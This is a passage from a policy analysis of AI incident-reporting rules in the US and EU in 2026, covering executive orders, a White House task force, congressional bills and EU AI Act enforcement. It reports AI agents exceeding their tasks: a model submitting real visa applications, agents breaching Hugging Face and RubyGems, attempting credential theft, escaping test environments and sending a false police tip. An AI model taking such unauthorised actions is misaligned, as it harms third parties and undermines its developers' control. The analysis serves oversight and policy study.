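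Companies could have declined the review, so none needed an exemption. The episode is therefore evidence about lobbying against government oversight, but only weak evidence about how firms respond to mandatory reporting. The closest link between the two is Sacks's second objection, which was to a duty that did not yet exist.

Trump signed a different order on 2 June. The Associated Press noted in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) that it was not immediately clear how much the text had changed. Press accounts of the draft and law firms' summaries of the signed order allow a partial comparison.

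| | Draft of May 2026 | Order signed on 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access | Up to 90 days before release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Models | The most advanced | Those above a threshold for hacking ability, which officials set with a classified benchmark |
| Agencies | National security agencies | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
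| Licensing | No official licensing regime | Explicit ban on mandatory licensing or preclearance |

The order gave officials 60 days to develop the benchmark (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) and until 1 August to design the voluntary framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* reports the 30 days, and Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* reports the licensing ban. Ropes & Gray (2026) describe the result as voluntary in form, though it is also this administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

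The clearest change is the shorter window, which addresses Sacks's complaint about delay. The ban on licensing would address the other complaint, but the draft may already have contained a similar provision. A future president could also revoke the ban, as Trump revoked Biden's order. The order of events suggests that the calls led to a weaker review, but no public document shows who asked for which change.

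### Export controls and the fear of retaliation

Ten days after signing the order, the administration went well beyond voluntary review. It imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The administration then pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its Sol model to about 20 government-approved partners.

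Executives told Politico that this was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The comparison is reasonable at least for the 2024 reporting proposal, which gave officials no power to stop a release. SIIA, which had asked for a lighter version of that proposal, now said there was "a real need for a formal process" and wanted the federal government to establish one in an order or a law.

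Some companies say they fear that lobbying too hard could bring export controls or other retaliation. An adviser who works with several frontier developers described them as "walking on eggshells". These sources are mostly anonymous and have an interest in appearing vulnerable, but the June controls make the fear credible. In the earlier inequality, retaliation is part of L, the loss from asking. If a firm thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a campaign will provoke a suspension costing $500 million, L rises by $25 million. That alone would deter the large developer in the earlier example, whose expected gain from lobbying was $20.5 million.

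The risk is probably lower for a person who can phone the president than for a company already in dispute with the government, as Anthropic was after the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February. A trade association can also speak for members that would rather not be named. Companies' public silence about a federal rule is therefore weak evidence that they accept it.

Outsiders know little about how the voluntary reviews work. In August the White House gave a handful of companies a high-level description of the framework but did not publish the details, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The companies under review can therefore comment on terms that nobody else has seen. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right have asked for the details to be released.

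### The task force's instruction to report incidents

On 29 September, six AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising internal monitoring, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. President Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing" and the accord "morally binding". Five days later he announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's new official term for AI, "super intelligence".

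The task force's first case came from Anthropic. During a test, one of the company's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it. Over several months, Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, none of which the department processed. Anthropic reported the episode itself (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

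The task force did not specify which incidents companies should report or what a report should contain, and it threatened consequences without saying what they were. It is also unclear what law would oblige a company to comply. The task force's first formal meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days later Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026), which implies that no such requirement existed yet. The government could still act against a developer under general laws, such as those on unfair business practices. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's leaders. A company might be punished under those laws for the harm an incident caused, or for a misleading statement about it, but they do not set a deadline for telling the White House.

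Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is working with AI developers to design a more definite process for them to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safeguards). The task force has 120 days from its first meeting, until mid-February 2027, to settle its recommendations. That gives companies four months to press for a narrow list of reportable incidents.

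The day after that meeting, the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published much more precise voluntary guidance. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromises its operator's controls, whether or not an outsider is harmed. An event is not primarily a control incident if someone else tricked the agent into misbehaving. The guidance also covers near misses that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident, and gives companies channels for reporting both incidents and near misses.

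The Hugging Face breach would easily fit this definition, though it fell outside California's. Following the guidance also takes more work, because a company has to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and analyse the causes. But a company can ignore the guidance without penalty, and a thorough analysis creates evidence that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use. Hoefer points out that a more candid report is more useful both to engineers trying to prevent a repeat and to lawyers trying to prove what the company knew.

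The word "immediately" also doesn't specify when the reporting period starts. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered it in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, most of which had passed before Anthropic discovered the tip.

### Who the November liability relief protects

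In November the task force urged government agencies to go easier on companies after cyber incidents. Reports differ on who would benefit. According to a Bloomberg report, carried in Arabic by Shorouk News as *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an unnamed official said that agencies should limit liability for the next 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would be more willing to report serious security incidents. If this account is right, the administration had offered developers a safe harbour, a promise that firms will escape some or all penalties for the incidents they report.

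Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* gives a different account. The task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences were overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. Its statement refers to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which describes victims of attacks. This wording is better evidence than a second-hand summary of what an anonymous official told a reporter, so the relief most likely protects companies that AI has been used against.

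An AI developer could still benefit as a victim, for example if thieves used AI to steal its model weights, but it would get no clear protection if its own models attacked someone else. In a repeat of the Hugging Face breach, the relief would help Hugging Face, while OpenAI would have the same reasons as before to keep quiet. Regulators may not follow the recommendation, and it would not stop lawsuits by private parties or by states such as California.

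The two accounts are partly compatible. Officials may hope that companies, including AI companies, will share more about attacks if regulators are less likely to punish them for weak defences. That would give the government better information about how attackers use AI, but little about developers losing control of their own models, which was the problem that led to the October warning.

### What the bills would require

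Three proposals show how differently Congress could write a federal reporting duty. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the shorter AI Incident Reporting Act alone on 25 June. Both bills went to committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) list no later action. Anthropic wrote the third proposal and shared it privately with members of Congress in the autumn, and Politico obtained a copy in October.

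| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | Any developer above 10^26 FLOP | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | The largest developers |
| What they must report | Weight theft, loss of control, catastrophic harm, and deception that raises catastrophic risk | Attempts to evade control, weight theft, dangerous capabilities, and some near misses | Critical safety incidents |
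| Who receives reports | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | Commerce, which informs leaders in Congress | Commerce |
| State incident-reporting laws | Overridden | Not overridden | Overridden |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same four categories of incident as the state laws but drops two of the conditions that California added in 2025. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not someone is hurt. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have qualified. The bill does not define loss of control, so developers could argue over whether minor escapes from a test environment count. They would have 72 hours to report once they have good reason to believe an incident occurred.

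The bill would fine any frontier developer up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. If the developer in the earlier example concealed an incident for 100 days, it could owe $100 million on top of the $200 million it would lose from the news. Reporting would then be the better choice if the developer put the chance of discovery above about 67 percent, compared with 99.5 percent under California's single fine. A court could impose much less than the maximum, but this is the first of the proposals with a penalty large enough to affect the decision.

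The same bill also makes reporting riskier for developers. State attorneys general could obtain incident reports on request and sue under the act. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and courts could review the initial provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days, only on constitutional grounds. The reporting section contains no safe harbour. As with California's proposed shutdown power, a developer's own report could help officials take its model off the market.

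The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, and would require it to consider doing so every two years, but would not let it lower them. If better algorithms made a model trained on 5 × 10^25 FLOP as dangerous as today's largest, only Congress could bring its developer under the act. Firms near a threshold could lobby for a higher one every two years without risking a lower one. The bill is stricter than the state laws on companies that spend heavily on AI but have little revenue. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI over three years counts as "large" even if its revenue over that period was barely above $50 million.

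The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report more kinds of information. A developer would have seven days to report signs that a model is evading oversight or resisting shutdown, and to report capabilities that could seriously help someone build weapons or attack infrastructure. It would also have to report near misses, but only when luck or a third party prevented the harm, not when its own safeguards did. This would limit the number of reports, but they would not show how often a developer's safeguards were the last thing preventing harm.

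Moran's bill tries to reduce the legal risk of disclosure. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local authority could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action. Agencies could still use a report to respond to a threat to public safety, and a plaintiff could rely on the same facts if it found them some other way. Under the bill, California could have used the victim's own records in court in the Hugging Face case, but not a company's report.

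The bill's maximum fine is $2 million a day, or $200 million for 100 days without reporting. Suppose half of the developer's $200 million loss comes from lawsuits and rules that depend on its own report. With a safe harbour covering that half, reporting would cost the developer $100 million, while being caught would cost $400 million including the fine. Reporting would therefore have the lower expected cost if the chance of discovery were above 25 percent. The one-half share is a guess, and no safe harbour could prevent the rest of the loss, such as lost customers.

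Commerce would decide whom the bill covers after consulting developers and others. Moran's office presented that consultation as a way to avoid unnecessary burdens on industry, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would therefore make the most important choice in the bill through a rulemaking, where the companies know far more than the officials about what the companies' models can do.

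Anthropic's draft is closer to the state laws, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that it borrows language from California. The draft builds on a framework Anthropic published in June. According to Quartz (2026), that framework covered models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on research. If the draft keeps those limits, a small developer that must report incidents to California today would not have to file a federal report. Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. To suspend a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

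### Which state laws would fall

Preemption was the most disputed part of an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft in June. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026), and DLA Piper (2026) thought it could displace the frontier AI laws of all three states. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

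The FRONTIER Act narrows the ban to disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the Act's targets. But the July version has no expiry date, so states would lose these powers permanently unless Congress changed the law.

The bill would also ban more state reporting rules than its own reporting duty would replace. States could not require developers to report any event that bears on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm, including near misses that the federal duty would not cover. The bill's definition of a developer has no compute threshold, so states probably could not require incident reports from companies below 10^26 FLOP either. California's plan to widen its own list of incidents would have no effect.

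The bill could also leave a gap in reporting. The section on state laws has no start date of its own, while Commerce would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. States might be unable to enforce their own reporting requirements for up to six months before developers could file federal reports. States could argue that SB 53 is not covered, because the section bars them from imposing "new" obligations, but the sponsors' summary is evidence against that reading.

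Whether preemption counts as relief depends on what replaces the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would give regulators more incident reports than the three states receive now, and the states' attorneys general could read them. State laws that apply to everyone would also remain in force, so California could probably still bring its public-nuisance suit against OpenAI. Anthropic's draft would replace the state duties with similar federal ones that states could not strengthen. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes critics who say the draft could also prevent state courts from suspending a dangerous model. Moran's bill would leave state duties in place but stop states from using what developers tell Commerce.

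### Who asked for which provisions

Obernolte's office defends the FRONTIER Act as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's statement). Technology groups similarly argue that differing state rules create too much compliance work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. That argument is weak for incident reports, because the three states already share a definition, but stronger for audits. Congress could eliminate duplicate incident filings by making one federal report count in every state, while still letting states ask for more.

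Anthropic's position is the best documented, because the company confirmed that the draft reflects its framework. It supported SB 53 in 2025, and in June 2026 it wrote that Congress should override state law only with a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Critics including Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's law, say the draft falls short of that standard. Bullock called the draft a reasonable bill but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, especially in the power to write rules and to order emergency shutdowns.

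Critics attribute those gaps to commercial self-interest. Bullock suggested that a company might instead distrust how the executive branch would use such powers. In June, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its models. Either motive would lead a developer to want a judge's approval required before an incident report could lead to a shutdown, so the motive cannot be inferred from the draft alone. The FRONTIER Act would also limit ad hoc action by making its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe.

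A separate Senate proposal has not been made public. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes talks among John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar about a duty to take reasonable precautions, which federal auditors could check, and about blocking some state laws. Frontier developers and advocacy groups commented on the draft text before its release, according to Semafor. A Newsquawk headline (2026), citing Punchbowl, attributes a delay to disagreements with Anthropic but does not specify which provisions the company disputed. By late September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026), and Trump had suggested that he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI.

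A stalled bill benefits developers that want no federal duty, but those that want to escape state duties need Congress to pass a law that overrides them. Unless it does so before the end of the year, New York's and Illinois's laws will take effect on 1 January 2027.

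## EU reporting for the most capable general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's reporting duties for the most capable models took effect in August 2025 and apply from 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*), but not these reporting duties. Unlike the state laws, the Act has a written procedure for companies to request an exemption for a single model.

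### Asking for an exemption under Article 52

The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), these providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from attackers and report serious incidents. Only the Commission enforces these duties, through its AI Office. The Commission's *Article 52* page gives the procedure for deciding which models count as having systemic risk.

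1. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk.
2. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it.
3. With that notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception because of its specific characteristics.
4. If the arguments do not persuade the Commission, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification.
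5. The Commission can also designate a model itself, even one below the threshold. The provider can ask it to reconsider after six months, and again six months after a refusal, but only with new reasons.

To win an exemption, a company must prove its case with evidence about its model. This serves a regulator better than a waiver that ends the flow of information. The exemption also depends on the model's risk rather than the company's costs, so the developers with the most dangerous models have the weakest case. If the Commission exempts a model by mistake, it stops receiving incident reports that might reveal the error, but it can designate the model later.

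However, a company that notifies the Commission on time may not yet have a finished model to test. According to the Act's explanatory text (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*), companies allocate compute well before a training run, so they usually know in advance that they will cross the threshold. If a developer spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a model that turns out far weaker than its rivals, its best argument for an exemption is the model's poor test results, which do not exist when the notification is due. Article 52 gives a right to reassessment only to providers of models that the Commission designated, so a provider whose early argument failed has no express right to try again with better data.

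It is unclear how many models companies have notified to the Commission, or how many classifications they have challenged. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protections, but Article 52 does not require it to publish companies' notifications and arguments or the reasons for its decisions. If a provider won an exemption, its model would not appear on the list, and outsiders could not tell it apart from a model that never crossed the threshold.

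### What a company must report after an incident

Article 55 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not set a deadline in days. Specific deadlines come from the voluntary Code of Practice, which METR summarises as follows.

| First report due within | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Critical infrastructure was seriously and irreversibly disrupted |
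| 5 days | Cybersecurity was seriously breached, for example because someone stole a model's weights |
| 10 days | Someone died |
| 15 days | People's health or fundamental rights, property or the environment suffered serious harm |

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the first report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the company's response, and any recommendations for the authorities. Later reports must add an analysis of root causes, covering what the model produced, what prompted it and which safeguards failed, along with any related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. Updates are due every four weeks, followed by a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

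A company that reported a breach on 1 September and resolved it on 1 December would file five documents: the first report, three updates and a final report by 30 January. California would require one short statement. The Code reduces the work a little by letting companies match the detail to the severity of the incident and group similar incidents in one report. The Commission published a template for the reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The template has no obvious field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, according to act legal.

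Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing under the Code, but it does not protect the company from penalties. The maximum fine for breaching the Act is much larger than California's, at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini (2026)). If the developer in the earlier example, which would lose $200 million from the news itself, had $10 billion in annual revenue, its maximum fine would be $300 million. Reporting would then be the better choice if the developer put the chance of discovery above 40 percent, compared with 99.5 percent under California's $1 million fine.

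### What companies asked for while experts wrote the Code

Independent experts drafted the Code in several rounds, and companies commented on each draft. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which is in the German parliament's lobby register, is model providers' joint response to the second draft. It is marked confidential and is unusually specific.

| Subject | The second draft, as the companies described it | What they wanted instead |
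|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | Detailed parameter counts | Broad bands |
| Computing resources | Number and type of hardware units | Estimated bands |
| Tests | A description of all tests and results | A general statement about any testing |
| Repeat evaluations | Every six months | After material changes |
| Outside evaluators | Access to a model's internals | Access only through the ordinary programming interface |
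| Future AI Office templates | A commitment to follow them | A commitment to consider them |

Some of these requests would have saved work, since repeating evaluations every six months is expensive and, the companies argued, diverts safety staff from more useful tasks. Others would have saved almost no work and make sense mainly as a way to reveal less. A developer knows exactly how many parameters its model has, and reporting a range takes as long as reporting the number. Reporting test results that the company already has also generally takes little work.

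Companies can have legitimate reasons to reveal less. The companies said that exact figures could expose trade secrets and that details such as the location of model weights could help attackers. But the main reason to ask for test results is to judge whether the tests found something dangerous, and the AI Office could not do that from a general statement that a company tested its model.

The companies asked for modest changes on incidents. They accepted a commitment to investigate a reasonable suspicion that their model had been involved in a serious incident, and the paper contains no request to drop incident reporting. They objected most firmly to giving evaluators deep access to models, which they called a "red line". They also wanted evaluators to have no power to publish results.

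The companies got part of what they wanted. According to METR's summary, the final Code says evaluators should have adequate access, which may include a model's internal workings, but only as far as security allows. The companies also wanted large-scale discrimination removed from the second draft's list of risks to assess. The Code's four main risks are now weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The submission does not prove that the companies caused either change, and the experts leading the drafting had themselves raised the question of discrimination.

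Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track corporate lobbying, argue that companies had better access than others. According to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, they found that nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model providers were US companies, while some 350 organisations from civil society, universities and European business had a more restricted role. Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers. Both complaints can be right, since developers can be outnumbered in the general process and still have meetings that others cannot attend.

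OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Earlier lobbying did not predict which companies would refuse, since Google, Meta and OpenAI had all pressed the EU in 2022 and 2023 to limit the Act's obligations on general-purpose models, according to a review by the Future of Life Institute.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not exempt it from reporting serious incidents, and it must show the Commission by other means that it complies. But it has not agreed to the Code's deadlines, so the only timing rule that clearly binds it is Article 55's requirement to report "without undue delay". It also has not accepted the Code's longer list of incidents.

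### A definition written for AI systems

The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, such as medical scanners or recruitment tools, not for the models inside them. They didn't change it when they added rules on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) applies the definition to the Hugging Face breach. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public evidence points to a serious violation of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which in this context appears to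 mean physical objects. On the wording alone, OpenAI had no duty to report the breach to Brussels, just as it had none in California.

In its guidelines, the Commission reads the definition of a serious incident more widely, to include "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights. The five-day deadline comes from a similar item in the Code. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains.

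It is also unclear whether a breach "related to the model" includes attacks by the model on others, or only attacks on the model itself. The Institute for Law & AI favours the wider meaning. The guidelines mention a model exfiltrating itself, so a model can evidently be the attacker. The Code lists cyber offence by models among the risks that companies must manage, and the reports are meant to alert the AI Office when such risks materialise. EU courts interpret laws by their purpose and context as well as their wording.

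The argument against the wider reading is that the Act lists four results and the guidelines in effect add a fifth. A company facing a fine of hundreds of millions would have a strong reason to argue in court that the Commission cannot expand a legal duty by publishing its opinion. The wider reading makes better sense of the law, but no court has ruled on it, and that uncertainty weakens the incentive to report. If the developer in the earlier example thought a $300 million fine had only a one-in-four chance of surviving an appeal, the expected fine would fall to $75 million. The developer would then report only if it put the chance of discovery above about 73 percent, compared with 40 percent if it were sure the fine would be upheld.

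### Models that nobody has released

Unreleased models create a separate problem, because the Act applies to models on the EU market and generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches that market. An internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July 2026. The attack began the same day, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

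The Institute for Law & AI argues that Sol's part in the attack was enough to require a report, because an incident counts if a covered model led to it even indirectly. A report that left out the internal model, the main cause of the attack, would hardly contain the "relevant information" the Act requires. If the internal model had acted alone, the argument for reporting would have been much weaker.

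A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* takes a broader position. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute this. The Act gives the official's view some support, because its exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and an agent that is breaking into a live company is operating in those conditions even if its developer intended a laboratory test.

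### The breach OpenAI reported and the one it did not

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported their incidents to the Commission before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission therefore had a report on an event that California's law did not cover, and the Act allows it to share such information with American regulators.

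In an earlier incident, on 11 May 2026, AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public registry of code for the Ruby programming language (The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*). RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 files (The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*). Three independent researchers published evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI only in September.

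OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site, but said they used it to reach the internet for harmless tasks and public information. The researchers said the agents had tried to steal users' credentials through an unknown flaw and run their own code on the servers of a related site, RubyDoc.info. RubyGems found no evidence that the attempts on its own systems succeeded, and could not determine whether AI agents had created the packages.

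A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also did not report an incident in which its agents took over a German-language website and used it as a message board. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

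It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke the law over RubyGems. If the attempts to steal credentials failed, the event was a near miss, and neither the Act nor the guidelines clearly require a company to report a near miss on its own. If the researchers are right that code ran on RubyDoc.info's servers, that looks more like a completed breach, though the Commission might still not consider it "serious".

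Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty narrowly, since the incident it reported seems to be the worst of those known. Alternatively, OpenAI may have reported only what others were about to discover. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, so OpenAI could expect the story to come out, whereas nobody had publicly tied the RubyGems packages to OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may also have believed its agents were harmless, or not have known what they had done. Anthropic's conduct is a reason for caution about the cynical explanation, because it searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs, found three intrusions and told the Commission about them.

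### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for source code, model weights and any access that the provider's own employees have. They can also require the provider to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators looked at. In urgent cases, the regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

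These powers reduce its dependence on what companies choose to report, but the unit had only 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web. It prefers to start with informal discussions and uses formal powers if those fail, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026).

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These companies had not needed an exemption to go a year without publishing the summaries, because the Commission could not fine them during that time.

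In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacks. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first test of the rules. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

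Both companies facing proceedings briefed the Commission in July. This may be unavoidable, since their models attacked other organisations, but it could discourage other developers from reporting their own incidents. The Commission has not offered protection to companies that come forward, though it has said that those that follow the Code can expect "increased trust".

Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that approach, it could fine the companies without proving that a cyberattack is a serious incident, and the scope of the reporting duty would remain uncertain.

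## EU high-risk systems: self-declared exemption and postponed duties

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as hiring tools and credit-scoring programs. A company that sells one can often declare that it is not high-risk without asking anyone, whereas a developer that wants an exemption for one of its most capable models has to persuade the Commission. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier and postponed them.

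### How a provider exempts its own system

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety check under EU law, or is itself such a product. The second is when the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) intends it for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam scoring or credit decisions. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents.

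Article 6(3) offers a way out of the second category for systems that pose no significant risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) lists four conditions, of which a system has to meet at least one:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result.
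- It prepares material for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone's performance, reliability or behaviour. The Commission also interprets the four conditions strictly in its draft guidelines. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by having a person approve the system's output, or by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts.

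A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before selling the system, give that assessment to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. No official has to approve the claim. In the earlier inequality, the chance of success (p) starts at 100 percent and the cost of asking (L) is close to zero, so the main restraint on a provider is the risk that an authority will check. Article 80 of the Act lets national authorities re-examine a system, order the provider to comply, and fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

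### A tool that sorts job applications

In recruitment, the line between high-risk and exempt systems can be fine. The draft guidelines contain dozens of workplace examples, which Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) and McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026) summarise.

| What the tool does | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Organises CVs into a searchable database without scoring anyone | Exempt under Article 6(3) |
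| Schedules interviews | Exempt under Article 6(3) |
| Checks a credential and returns only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" | Exempt under Article 6(3) |
| Scores, ranks or shortlists applicants | High-risk |
| Combines background checks into a "risk" score | High-risk |
| Helps an applicant tailor a CV | Not covered |

Suppose a software company sells the first tool and concludes that organising CVs is a narrow procedural task. It documents this conclusion, registers the product and has no further duties under the high-risk rules. A year later, customers ask for a button that puts the best candidates first. The new version evaluates applicants, so it is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every CV and makes every decision.

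Even if the company calls the button "improved search", a search that lists the most suitable applicants first is ranking them. According to Freshfields, a description that does not match what the system does gives the provider no protection. But an official who reads the database entry sees only the provider's description, and has to request the assessment or test the product to learn how the search orders its results.

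An exempt company also doesn't have to file incident reports, because only providers of high-risk systems must file them. If the "improved search" consistently ranks women below equally qualified men, the high-risk rules don't require the company to tell anyone, although that report would be the clearest sign that it should never have claimed the exemption. The database entry may be the only thing that leads an authority to the product.

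### Incident reports under Article 73

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) in the country where the incident happened. "Serious incident" has the same meaning here as for general-purpose models.

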